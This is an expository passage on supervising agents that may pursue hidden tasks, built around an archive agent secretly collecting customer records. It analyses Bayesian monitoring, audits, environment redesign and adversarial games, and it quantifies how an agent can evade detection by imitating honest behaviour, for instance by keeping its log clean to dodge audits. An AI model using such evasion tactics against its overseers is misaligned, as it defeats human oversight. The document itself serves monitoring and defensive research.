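The manager's claim had a time limit of three entries, but she might also want to know whether any log, however long, could raise her belief in H above some level c. This is easy to answer for the archive, because enough unusual entries in a row will raise her belief above any level short of certainty. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, prove that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every model. The result applies to an observer who remembers all her observations, as the manager does when she updates her belief with the filter.

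Van der Meyden and Patra's proof uses a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a word one letter at a time and moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. It accepts the word if the probability of ending in one of certain final states is above a fixed threshold. Mathematicians already knew that no program can always determine whether such a machine accepts at least one word. Van der Meyden and Patra turn the machine into a hidden Markov model. At each step, the observer sees a random letter, and the hidden state changes as the machine's state would after reading that letter. The observer's belief that the hidden state is final then equals the probability that the machine would end in a final state after reading the same word. A program that could always determine whether some log raises this belief above the threshold could therefore also determine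 whether the machine accepts at least one word, which is impossible.

The corresponding problem without probabilities is decidable. If the model is finite, an observer who tracks only which states are possible has only finitely many sets of states to distinguish. A probabilistic belief can take infinitely many values, so a program that keeps trying longer logs may never reach a point where it can stop.

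This makes the time limit in the manager's claim more important than it looked. For three entries, or any fixed number, a program can list the possible logs and calculate the belief after each. According to van der Meyden and Patra, existing tools for beliefs that change over time handle only formulas that cover a limited period ahead, not "at all times in the future". A manager who needs an answer without a time limit must rely on her model being simple enough for a special argument, as the archive is.

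The problem is somewhat easier if the observer knows the time but remembers only her latest observation. Earlier researchers had found an algorithm for a closely related logic, and it works for nearly all thresholds. The exceptions include cases as hard as the Skolem problem, which is to determine whether a sequence ever reaches zero when each term is a fixed combination of the previous few. The Skolem problem has been open since the 1930s.

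Richer formulas can again make the problem undecidable, even for this forgetful observer. Van der Meyden and Patra show this for formulas that multiply and add probabilities from different times, using a single fixed model with only four states. Stating that an eavesdropper has learned nothing about a password, for instance, requires comparing probabilities from different times, because the eavesdropper's present belief must equal the prior. Being unsure of the password isn't enough, since the eavesdropper may have been more unsure before.

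### Degrees of observability

The formulas about the archive have treated the agent's behaviour as fixed. Mu, Motamed and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*, extend a logic that also has variables for strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, depending on what an agent has observed. They add two operators, both of which build on opacity:

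- A property is observable to an agent if no course of events that has the property looks the same to that agent as one that lacks it.
- The degree of observability is the probability, given that the property holds, that events unfold in a way that no course of events without the property could imitate.

In an example from Mu and colleagues, a thief may be copying a sender's messages. With probability 0.1 the thief copies a message and triggers a warning, and with probability 0.1 the thief copies it without a warning. Otherwise the theft fails. The sender can't distinguish a theft without a warning from a failed theft, so the theft is not observable, but its degree of observability is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5.

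For the manager, the degree of observability of H is zero, because a tidying agent could have produced any log. Suppose instead that an agent with H needs an unguarded copy of the database, as before, and finds one with probability 0.7. From then on it occasionally sends a file outside, which a tidying agent never does. The degree is then 0.7. The disclosure that Bérard and colleagues measure would be 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.035, because it also includes the 0.05 prior probability that an agent has H. The degree is the better measure of how well a supervisor's log exposes hidden tasks, because it does not depend on her prior for H. Like disclosure, though, it counts only logs that make her certain the agent has H.

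Model checking for the full logic is undecidable, even with a single agent. Mu and colleagues prove that it becomes decidable if strategies are memoryless, meaning that each action depends only on the agent's current observation. Even then, the memory their method needs can grow triply exponentially with the length of the formula and doubly exponentially with the size of the system. The restriction excludes some agents that a supervisor would worry about, such as one that behaves impeccably for a while after a run of unusual log entries. That agent needs to remember what is in the log, unless its current observation includes that information.

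With variables for strategies, the order of the words "every" and "some" changes what a formula means. One of Mu and colleagues' examples concerns agents that keep the degree of observability of some behaviour at 0.1 or less, provided that the behaviour has a probability of at least 0.9. They describe strategies that work whatever the observer does. Their formula has the order reversed, so it is true if, for each of the observer's strategies, the agents have a strategy that works, possibly a different one each time. That is enough for an agent that knows how the manager will watch it, but otherwise the agent needs one strategy that works against all of the manager's.

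## Agents that act with the observer in mind

So far, we have assumed that an agent with task H produces an unusual entry four times in ten, whether or not anyone reads its log. The manager's filter, alarms and tests all rely on this assumption. But an agent that takes her into account can act more as she expects a tidying agent to act. The probabilities in her table then depend partly on how she monitors the agent.

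### A more careful agent

Suppose a careful agent with task H produces unusual entries at a rate of 0.15, while an open agent keeps to the 0.4 in the table. If the manager knows about the lower rate, an unusual entry has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, and a routine entry has a ratio of 0.94. The average log likelihood ratio is

0.15 × log(0.15 / 0.1) + 0.85 × log(0.85 / 0.9) ≈ 0.0608 − 0.0486 = 0.0122

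She therefore gains 0.0122 nats of evidence per entry, compared with 0.311 from the open agent. A nat is the unit of evidence used with natural logarithms. She needs 5.89 nats to move from a belief of 0.05 to 0.95, which takes about 480 entries from this agent and 19 from the open one.

The agent has cut its rate of unusual entries by less than a factor of three, but the wait is 25 times as long. When two rates are close, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap makes the wait about four times as long.

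### An observer who expects the wrong behaviour

Now suppose the manager has never thought of a careful agent and still expects a rate of 0.4 under H. Her log odds change by an average of

0.15 × log(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.85 × log(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.208 − 0.345 = −0.137

per entry. The agent has task H, but the longer she reads, the more confident she becomes that it is tidying. If 15 of the first 100 entries are unusual, an informed manager's belief in H rises from 0.05 to 0.15, while hers falls to about 1 in 16 million.

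Expecting too few unusual entries does much less harm than expecting too many. The table shows the average change in log odds per entry and the time to reach a belief of 0.95.

| Rate the manager expects under H | Open agent (0.4) | Careful agent (0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.311, about 19 entries | −0.137, belief in H falls |
| 0.15 | +0.128, about 46 entries | +0.0122, about 480 entries |

A manager who prepares for a careful agent and gets an open one still reaches the right answer, but more slowly. She can also put both versions of H on her list, each with a prior of 0.025. The careful version then starts with half the odds it would have alone, which adds only about 57 entries to the wait.

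Checking whether the leading candidate predicts the log well would also help. In 300 entries, a tidying agent should produce about 30 unusual ones, give or take 5, and a careful agent about 45. Fewer than one tidying agent in a hundred would reach 45, so the manager could tell that something was wrong even if she didn't know what. This check relies on the 0.1 being accurate.

### A lower limit on the errors

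However cleverly the manager reads a short log, she can't avoid a certain number of errors. Her miss rate is the share of agents with H that she doesn't report. If she ignored the log and reported agents at random, her miss rate and her false alarm rate would add up to 1. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound limits how far below 1 any test can bring them:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½ × exp(−D)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of whole logs. When the entries are independent, it equals the divergence per entry times the number of entries.

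Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives several proofs. One of them compares the probabilities p and q that the two tasks give to each possible log:

1. Take the smaller of p and q for every log and add them up. The total is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance. The larger ones add up to 1 + d.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (1 − d) × (1 + d) is at least the square of the sum of √(p × q) over all logs.
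3. By Jensen's inequality, that square is at least exp(−D).
4. Since 1 + d is at most 2, it follows that 1 − d is at least ½ × exp(−D). No test can bring the two error rates to a total below 1 − d.

The table gives the results for twenty entries.

| | Open agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence D | 6.22 | 0.245 |
| Bretagnolle-Huber bound | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| Lowest total a test can achieve | 0.09 | 0.73 |

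The manager gets the total of 0.73 by reporting every agent with at least three unusual entries. She then accuses 32 percent of tidying agents and misses 40 percent of careful ones. She can't get a lower total from twenty entries, even if she knows the careful agent's rate exactly.

The bound is well below the achievable total in both cases, so it rules out smaller totals but does not estimate the actual one. An older result, Pinsker's inequality, gives a better limit of 0.65 for the careful agent, but it gives no limit once D exceeds 2, and D is above 2 for the open agent. The Bretagnolle-Huber bound always gives some limit, which makes it useful for longer logs. For example, it implies that the manager needs at least 132 entries to bring both error rates down to 5 percent for a careful agent, though a test of fixed length needs about 470.

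### What imitation costs the agent

Acting like a tidying agent can slow down the hidden task. Suppose each unusual entry from an agent with H means it has opened one customer record. In 100 entries, the open agent opens about 40 records and the careful agent about 15. If the assignment ends there, the careful agent has opened less than half as many records as it could have.

Without a time limit, the manager is worse off with the careful agent, which has opened about 72 records by the time her belief in H reaches 0.95, compared with about 8 for the open agent. How much an agent loses by imitation also depends on its hidden task. An agent that needs thousands of records loses a lot by going slowly, while one that needs a single file loses almost nothing. A supervisor may be able to redesign the task so that the agent loses more by imitation.

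Time spent on a hidden task can also leave gaps in the assigned one. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, finds that Bayesian networks detect deception better when they include negative evidence, meaning things that did not happen, as well as positive observations. Suppose a tidying agent moves a contract into storage in one entry out of ten, and an agent with H does so in only one out of twenty. Forty entries with no contract moved are then about nine times as probable under H as under A. The manager misses this evidence if she only looks for odd folders. But an agent that does all of its assigned work while also gathering records leaves no such gap.

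### Observers who make predictable mistakes

All of this assumes that the manager applies Bayes' rule correctly. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, model an observer who doesn't. They want to predict which goal a person watching an agent will believe in, whether or not it is the agent's real goal. They start from the planning method of Ramírez and Geffner, which compares the costs of plans, and add three human weaknesses:

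- Confirmation bias: a confidence factor between 0 and 1 controls how much the cost differences count. It is 1 when the agent's latest move fits the goal the observer already favours, and it drops quickly when the move doesn't fit.
- Selective attention: if several things happen at once, the observer remembers only one of them. She picks it by how conspicuous it is and how well it fits an efficient plan for some goal on her list.
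- Memory decay: memories fade at every step and eventually disappear. If the observer forgets where the agent started, she judges its efficiency from the wrong place.

In a constructed example of confirmation bias, an agent zigzags across a grid with three goals and arrives at goal 2. The standard method then gives goal 2 the highest probability, 0.49, while the biased observer gives it 0.045 and goal 3 0.955. An earlier move straight towards goal 3 had raised her confidence factor to 1. Some later moves that didn't fit goal 3 had factors below 0.01, so they had little effect on her estimate.

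Some of this error comes from double counting. The cost difference at each step already covers every move the observer remembers, but the model multiplies it by her previous belief, which includes most of the same moves. A correct filter would use each observation only once. Masters and colleagues accept that double counting may be an error, but they think people make it too. They cite an experiment in which people watching an agent settled on a goal too early and then stuck with it.

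In a simpler version of the bias, the manager of the archive gives an entry only half its weight when it counts against the task she currently favours, so an unusual entry multiplies the odds of H by 2 instead of 4. If the task is fixed, her belief in H after the log r, u, u, r, u is 0.158 instead of 0.600.

Knowing that deception is likely may not protect an observer. Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) point out in *Extended Goal Recognition*, a companion article on stage magic, that magicians reliably deceive audiences who expect it, in full view. The audience knows that there is a trick but not where to look. Similarly, if the manager suspected a hidden task but had the wrong one on her list, the agent's important actions would seem irrelevant to her. A computer running the filter doesn't forget entries or lose interest in them, so these weaknesses matter mainly when people read the log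 themselves or decide which alarms to follow up.

### Deceptive eye movements

An observer's model can also account for deception. *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze* (Le, Singh and Miller, 2021) describes a program that infers a player's goal from the player's moves and gaze, since gaze may reveal plans. If the player looks at a goal for unusually long, the program treats it as a possible decoy. It reduces that goal's weight and increases the weight of other goals that the player could see without looking at them directly.

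In the first experiment, 30 people each steered a vehicle across grids with three to six possible goals. They played ten maps in each of three rounds. In the first round they simply went to their goal, and in the second they chose routes to deceive an observer. Before the third round, they learned that the observer would also use their eye movements, and they tried to deceive with those too.

The second experiment used Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim railway routes and benefit from guessing each other's plans. Forty people played in pairs. In one round, the eye tracker followed the gaze of a player who didn't know the opponent could see it. In the other, it followed the gaze of a player who knew and tried to mislead the opponent.

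The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal during play.

| Condition | Moves only | Moves and gaze, assuming honesty | Moves and gaze, allowing for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, nothing deceptive | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| Grid, deceptive route | 35% | 38% | 39% |
| Grid, deceptive route and gaze | 40% | 30% | 41% |
| Ticket to Ride, natural gaze | 20% | 49% | 54% |
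| Ticket to Ride, deceptive gaze | 12% | 45% | 59% |

A deceptive route alone brought the program's accuracy close to chance, which is between 17 and 33 percent depending on the number of goals. When players also deceived with their eyes, a program that trusted their gaze did worse than one that ignored it. Allowing for deception removed this disadvantage but made the program no more accurate than using the moves alone, although it settled on the right goal earlier. In Ticket to Ride, players' gaze revealed far more than their moves, even when they tried to mislead. Le and colleagues suggest that players had to keep looking at the routes they wanted because the map was too complicated to remember.

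Allowing for deception makes an observer's inferences less accurate when people are honest. With gaze as the only evidence, it lowered the average probability of the true goal from 62 to 43 percent in the first round, but raised it from 24 to 33 percent in the third. An observer therefore needs some idea of how common deception is before deciding whether to allow for it.

Players' gaze also changed when they tried to deceive. In the third round, they looked longer at false goals, less at the true one, and much further away from the vehicle they were steering. The rounds always came in the same order, so practice may account for part of the difference. The players were also deceiving on instruction, and someone with a strong motive and time to prepare might show fewer signs of it.

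### When people become suspicious

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, studied when people start to suspect an agent. They showed 30 participants videos of warehouse robots that might steal boxes, hospital robots that might sabotage a scanner, and vehicles that might bring together the ingredients for a bomb. Participants could press a button to mark the agent as suspicious and then another to stop it, or they could declare it safe. The study produced 430 usable trials.

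Some agents went directly to a safe or a dangerous goal. Others loitered near a dangerous goal, kept their goal ambiguous, or made misleading detours. The table shows each agent's distance from the nearest dangerous goal when the participant became suspicious.

| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Stopped | Steps before suspicion | Distance in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
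| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Misleading detours | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

Participants suspected the misleading agents almost as often as those that went directly to a dangerous goal, but later. They let the ambiguous and misleading agents get about three steps closer to the goal than the direct ones before marking them. A supervisor could therefore have too little time to intervene, even if she eventually catches nearly every agent.

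Loitering kept people undecided the longest, with an average of 8.2 actions between marking the agent as suspicious and stopping it, compared with 2.5 for an agent that went directly to a dangerous goal. Masters and colleagues regard suspicion as uncertainty about a motive rather than a strong belief that the motive is bad. They therefore call loitering the most suspicious behaviour, though the direct approach led more participants to press the button.

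As in the simulated airport, most alarms would be false if dangerous agents were rare. If 5 percent of agents were dangerous, as in the manager's prior, and people stopped them at the rates for misleading detours and safe goals, only about a quarter of the stopped agents would be dangerous. Four of the five behaviours in the experiment involved a dangerous goal, and participants had heard that someone might have manipulated the robots. People would probably press the button less often if most agents were harmless.

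### Each side modelling the other

If the manager expects a rate of 0.4, an agent with H might slow down to 0.15. If she foresees this and changes her likelihood ratios, the agent might slow down to 0.12, and then she needs about 2,800 entries even if she knows the rate. She can foresee that too. Each adjustment makes sense given the other side's last one, and the reasoning has no obvious place to stop.

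It can also lead a suspicious auditor to count unusual entries as evidence of H and routine ones as evidence that the agent is hiding H, so that he concludes the task is H whatever he reads. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because if one kind of entry is more probable under H than under A, the other must be less probable. A log with very few unusual entries is evidence of H only if agents with H produce fewer of them than tidying agents do. If an agent was so cautious that it produced them at a rate of 0.05, a manager who knew this rate would need about 350 entries to expose it, fewer than for an agent with a rate of 0.15.

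Game theory replaces the endless adjustments with an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, analyse a game similar to the archive example. There is a known probability that the agent is an attacker, who can choose how often each observation occurs. Some choices carry a larger penalty than others. The observer reads a fixed number of observations, then decides once whether the agent is an attacker. The attacker wants to go undetected while keeping the penalty low, and the observer wants to keep a weighted sum of misses and false alarms low.

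Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that this game has an equilibrium in which the observer uses likelihood ratio tests. They also show that the errors at every equilibrium fall exponentially as the number of observations grows, at the same rate as if the attacker always made the choice that takes the least effort. This is plausible because, with a long enough log, a laborious disguise barely improves the attacker's chances. If 0.4 is the rate that takes the least effort for an agent gathering records, the result seems to suggest that the manager need not worry much about careful agents.

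However, the result about error rates assumes that the attacker can't copy honest behaviour exactly, and that every choice available to it is closer in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the cheapest choice than to honest behaviour. In the archive, the dividing line is 23 percent unusual entries, where the manager's original test favours neither hypothesis on average. The result therefore applies only to agents that this test would eventually catch anyway, which excludes an agent that makes 15 percent of its entries unusual.

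According to *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022), other researchers have extended these games to let the observer decide when to stop reading, or to let the adversary influence the observations under both hypotheses. In the archive, this adversary might be someone who can alter the log whichever task the agent has. Honest agents may also adapt to being watched. If tidying agents started avoiding odd folders and their rate fell to 0.05, a manager who knew this would need only about 84 entries to expose an agent whose rate is 0.15.

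### What an equilibrium settles

In *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), the observer is a defender who has to act as well as form a belief. An attacker moves through a network towards one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. After every move, the defender commits resources to one of the goals and can't take them back. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal, so it may gain from moving towards the other one, but the detour gives the defender more time.

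Rostobaya and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the defender follows a simple rule. It uses the distance to whichever goal was more probable at the start:

probability of defending that goal = new progress towards it / time the move took

New progress is how much closer the attacker gets to the goal than it has been before. If a move takes 2 units of time and brings the attacker 1.5 units closer, the defender protects the goal with probability 0.75. A move of that length gives the defender 2 units of resources, so the goal receives 1.5 units on average, equal to the new progress. Over the whole route, the expected resources add up to at least the attacker's starting distance, which is what the defender would have committed if it had known the goal from the start. An attacker whose real goal is the more probable one therefore gains nothing on average by deceiving the defender.

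This guarantee holds against every attacker strategy, so the defender doesn't have to know how the attacker thinks or even update a belief. But it covers only the more probable goal. An attacker heading for the other goal can still benefit when its route also makes progress towards the more probable one, because the defender then wastes resources on the more probable goal.

The manager can't rely on an equilibrium in the same way if she doesn't know what the agent wants or what imitation costs it. She would have to guess parts of the game she was solving, and the agent might not play its equilibrium strategy anyway. The game that Rostobaya and colleagues study is zero-sum, but Yasodharan and Loiseau's is not, because the attacker's costs are not the observer's gains. Games that aren't zero-sum can have several equilibria, and a strategy from one may do badly against an opponent who follows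 another.

An equilibrium also doesn't always determine what the observer should believe. Rostobaya and colleagues update the defender's belief with Bayes' rule, using the probability of each move under the attacker's equilibrium strategy. If the attacker makes a move that has zero probability under this strategy for both goals, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and their definition leaves the belief unspecified. The manager could face this problem if the agent opened a folder that no equilibrium strategy would lead it to open, and she would need another way to interpret that action.

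## What a supervisor can change to learn more

If the manager only reads the log, she needs about 480 entries to become 95 percent sure that the careful agent has H. But she also decides which records to check, which folders the agent can reach, and how it should do its work. These choices affect the probabilities in her table, so by changing them she may be able to learn the agent's task much sooner.

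### What an audit is worth

Suppose the manager can have someone audit the agent by checking which files it has copied and where it has sent them. An audit finds something suspicious with probability 0.3 if the agent has H and 0.01 if it is tidying. The average evidence from one audit when H is true is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.01) + 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.99) ≈ 1.02 − 0.24 = 0.78 nats

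This is about two and a half times what the manager gets from one log entry by the open agent. The table also shows how much evidence each source gives for A when the agent is tidying.

| Source | Nats for H, if H is true | Nats for A, if A is true |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry, open agent expected | 0.311 | 0.226 |
| Log entry, careful agent expected | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Audit | 0.78 | 0.31 |

An audit changes the manager's belief much more when it finds something than when it finds nothing. A finding multiplies the odds of H by 30, which raises her belief in H from 0.05 to 0.61. If the audit finds nothing, her belief falls only to 0.036, because most audits of agents with H also find nothing.

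Audits are most useful against the careful agent. One audit gives the manager as much information as about 64 of that agent's log entries, provided that working slowly doesn't also make the agent harder to audit. But a second audit of the same files would mostly repeat the first, so the manager can't count on another 0.78 nats from it.

### Choosing where to look

In active goal recognition, the observer plans how to get observations, whereas most research on goal recognition assumes that it simply receives them. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer who can place one monitor on a map. The agent is heading for one of two goals, and the monitor reports only whether the agent passes. The agent will very probably pass a spot that is on the best route to both goals, but detecting it there would reveal little about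 its goal. A spot on the way to only one goal is more informative.

The manager could similarly set an alert on one folder. An alert on the archive's index would not change her belief, because an agent opens the index with probability 0.95 under either task. Suppose she instead chooses a customer folder that an agent opens with probability 0.8 under H and 0.1 under A. If the alert goes off, her belief in H rises from 0.05 to 0.30. If the assignment ends without an alert, her belief falls to about 0.012.

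The filter needs only a small change. Its emission probability becomes P(o | s, u), where s is the agent's situation and u is the observer's situation, such as which folder has the alert. The observer keeps a joint belief about the agent's goal and situation, and chooses actions that should reduce its uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues find these actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. They score an observer by how early its belief in the true goal passes a threshold and stays above it. If the belief passes the threshold for the last time at step 40 of 100, the score is 0.6.

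In tests on a grid, the joint belief did significantly better than passive goal recognition. The search did about as well as a strong method designed for the grid, without needing specialised knowledge of it.

They assume that the agent doesn't know about the observer and behaves the same wherever the observer looks. If an agent with H knows about the alert, it may avoid that folder, and then the alert not going off is no longer evidence against H. The alert still keeps the agent out of the folder, which helps if the agent can't get the same records elsewhere.

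### Choosing when to look

An observer may also have other work to do. Amato and Baisero represent this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds actions and rewards to a hidden Markov model. At every step, the observer can do its own work, look at the agent, or act on a guess about the agent's goal. A solution is a rule that specifies an action for each possible belief.

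In one of the two simulated problems, an agent walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits there. The observer gains 10 points for each step of its own work and loses 2 each time it checks where the agent is. It gains 100 points for opening the right door once the agent is there and loses 100 for a mistake. In the other, the observer has to find an agent on a map and help it at the last of the four task stations the agent visits. The table shows the average scores over 1,000 runs.

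| Observer | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the agent's position for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Decides when to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Does only its own work | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Does only goal recognition | 68.1 | 53.3 |

The observer that decides when to look does nearly as well as one that sees the agent's position all the time. In the corridor, it does its own work for the first few steps, because an early look would reveal little about the agent's destination, and then looks once. If the agent is waiting at a door, the observer opens it. Otherwise it goes back to work and looks again later. These were small problems, and the program that found the observer's rules could not solve versions with more than about 6,000 states.

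The best time for the manager to audit an agent depends on her current belief. An audit reduces her uncertainty by an average of 0.045 bits of entropy when her belief is 0.05, and by 0.14 bits, about three times as much, when it is 0.5. She might therefore read the log first and audit only the agents that make her suspicious.

Suppose the supervisor reads three entries from each of a thousand agents, 50 of which have H and behave openly. If she audits only the agents for which her belief reaches 0.35, she will do about 44 audits and catch about 5 agents with H. Auditing all thousand would catch about 15 but take more than twenty times as many audits.

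This policy gives an agent with H a reason to keep its log clean. The manager would audit 35 percent of the open agents with H but only 6 percent of the careful ones. Auditing some agents at random as well would help, because a clean log does not prevent a random audit.

### Redesigning the environment

Goal recognition design changes the environment in advance so that agents with different goals have to act differently sooner. A common measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take without revealing its goal. The expected-case version weights each goal by how likely it is to be the true one.

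We can picture the archive as a map in which each folder is a room. From the entrance, the agent walks to a hall, where a north corridor and a south corridor begin. Each corridor has a first room and a second room. The contract storage, where the tidying agent is going, lies behind the second north room. The customer records, the goal under H, can be reached from the second room of either corridor. Both goals are four steps from the entrance, and we assume the agent takes a shortest route.

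| Route | Ambiguous steps, both doors open | Ambiguous steps, north door to the records closed |
|---|---|---|
| North, to the storage | 3 | 1 |
| North, to the records | 3 | Route closed |
| South, to the records | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 3 | 1 |

With both doors open, an agent taking the north route looks like a tidying agent until it enters the records. If the supervisor closes the north door, the agent's second step shows its corridor and therefore its goal, and neither goal is further away than before. If the agent has H with probability 0.05 and is equally likely to take either route to the records when both are open, closing the door reduces the expected number of ambiguous steps from 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.95 to 1.

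*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, by Ang, Chan and colleagues, gives an example of a grid with three possible goals. An agent can take as many as four steps along a shortest path, all the way to one of the goals, without revealing which of two goals it is heading for. Blocking three moves reduces this maximum to two steps.

A supervisor can also improve the sensors instead of closing paths. Suppose the archive log records only that the agent opened "a sales folder". Recording which folder might show the manager where the agent is going without restricting it. Wayllace, Keren and colleagues compare the two approaches in *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, using 40 problems, including one type in which an attacker moves through a computer network. The observer cannot see actions or tell some places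 apart. Actions can have random results, so the researchers measure the worst case as an average over those results.

A single change reduced the worst case in 83.3 percent of the problems, and two changes did so in 97.2 percent. Better sensors helped in 78.9 percent of cases, and removing actions helped in 56.8 percent. The largest reductions were from 79 steps to 38 with better sensors and to 48 with fewer actions. Wayllace and colleagues placed the starting points and goals at random, so a real building or computer system may benefit more or less.

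Finding the best changes can take a long time because a program may have to compare many combinations. When Wayllace and colleagues allowed up to three changes, their program did not finish within two days on 12 problems when it could only remove actions, 17 when it could only improve sensors, and 19 when it could do both.

### When the agent knows about the redesign

Goal recognition design originally assumed that agents take an optimal route, that the results of their actions are predictable, and that the observer sees every action. Later researchers relaxed each of these assumptions. But an agent that wants to avoid recognition may not take its optimal route, so the number of ambiguous steps on that route may not reflect what the agent will do.

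On the corridor map, closing the north door helps the manager even against an agent that plans around it. With the door closed, an agent with H could walk to the second north room, turn back, and take the south corridor to the records, so that it looks like a tidying agent for three steps instead of one. But this route takes eight steps, and turning back reveals the agent's task four steps before it reaches the records. The manager gets two steps' warning if the agent goes straight to the records, and none if the door is open and it takes the north route. If honest agents sometimes turn back too, she may have to wait until the agent enters the south corridor, which still leaves her two steps.

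Ang and colleagues model this kind of planning as a zero-sum game. At each step, the agent moves and the observer chooses a target to protect. In one example with two equally probable targets, the observer gains 10 points whenever it protects the right one, and it can expect 30.0 points on the original map. If it can penalize the agent for using three connections, choosing the best three raises this to 43.3, and a quicker method of choosing them gives 40.0.

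These scores don't directly measure how much earlier the observer recognises the target, because the game is zero-sum and the observer gains the 10 points the agent loses each time it uses a costly connection. The calculation limits both players to strategies that depend only on the agent's current position, so an observer who remembers the agent's route may be able to do better.

### Choosing the instructions

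A supervisor can also change what an honest agent does. In the archive, 10 percent of a tidying agent's entries are unusual, which makes an agent with H harder to detect. Suppose the manager gives the agent a list of folders that contain duplicates and tells it to open no others. A tidying agent's rate of unusual entries then falls to 2 percent, because it rarely needs to depart from the list.

If the open agent still produces unusual entries at a rate of 0.4, each entry now provides 0.90 nats of evidence instead of 0.311. For a careful agent with a rate of 0.15, the evidence per entry rises from 0.0122 to 0.18 nats, and reaching a belief of 0.95 takes about 33 entries instead of about 480. To stay as hard to detect per entry as before, the careful agent would have to lower its rate to about 0.045, so it would open fewer than a third as many customer records in the same number of entries.

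In *Deception in Supervisory Control*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) formulate the choice of instructions as an optimisation problem. The supervisor provides a reference policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and expects the agent to follow it. The agent may follow a different policy to reach its own goal. The supervisor sees the states the agent passes through but not its actions.

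They measure how much an agent's behaviour stands out by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's paths from the reference paths. For any reference policy, the agent can look for the policy with the smallest divergence that still reaches its goal with the probability it wants. The supervisor chooses the reference policy that makes this smallest divergence as large as possible:

maximum over reference policies of the minimum over agent policies of D(agent's paths ‖ reference paths)

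The reference policy must also complete the supervisor's own task with a required probability. Otherwise, she could make every deviation obvious by telling the agent to do nothing.

In their small example, an agent leaves a starting state for one of three places. The supervisor wants it to reach either of two acceptable places with probability at least 0.9, while the agent wants to reach the third with probability at least 0.1. One action always leads to an acceptable place. A riskier action leads to the third place with probability 0.1.

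Both actions satisfy the supervisor's requirement, but if the reference policy uses the risky action, the agent can reach its own goal as often as it wants just by obeying. If the reference policy uses the safe action, an obedient agent never reaches the third place, so a single visit there proves that the agent deviated. The table also includes reference policies that mix the two actions.

| How often the reference policy uses the risky action | Probability that an obedient agent reaches the third place | Smallest divergence, in nats |
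|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Never | 0 | Infinite |

Using the risky action only half the time barely helps. Starting from a belief of 0.05, the manager would still need to watch the same agent over about 285 assignments to reach 0.95. Using the risky action one time in ten would reduce that to about 41.

The infinite value also depends on honest agents never making mistakes. If they reached the third place by accident once in a thousand assignments, a visit would be strong evidence but not proof, and the smallest divergence would be about 0.37 nats.

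Karabag and colleagues prove that finding the best reference policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly. The agent's problem is easier, because a computer can efficiently find the agent's best response to a given reference policy. They propose methods that find a good reference policy, though not necessarily the best one, and a simplified version of the supervisor's problem that linear programming can solve.

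### What the changes cost

Restrictions can make honest work harder. Closing the north door doesn't lengthen any shortest route on the corridor map, but a tidying agent moving a file from the contracts to the customer records would have to go all the way round. Strict instructions can even reduce what the manager learns. If the list of folders is out of date, a tidying agent may have to depart from the list in 20 percent of its entries. The manager then learns only about 0.10 nats from an entry by the open agent, a third of what an entry provided without the list. A manager who introduces a new rule therefore needs to check how often honest agents have to break it.

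Audits take time and sometimes implicate honest agents. If the manager audits a thousand agents, each with her prior of 0.05 for H, the audits will flag about 15 agents with H and about 10 that are only tidying, and somebody will have to investigate all 25.

Closer monitoring can also expose private information about people who have nothing to do with the agent's task. An audit may involve opening personal letters, and a more detailed log may reveal which employees have files about their health or pay. The manager can limit this by having the auditor report only whether the audit found anything. The 0.78 nats come from that answer alone, so leaving out the details doesn't reduce that amount.

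Many of these changes also depend on guessing the hidden task correctly. Karabag and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the agent's goal, and goal recognition design starts from a list of possible goals. Suppose the agent on the corridor map is looking for payroll files in a room behind the second north room. Closing the door to the customer records would not expose it, and its first three steps would still match a tidying agent's.

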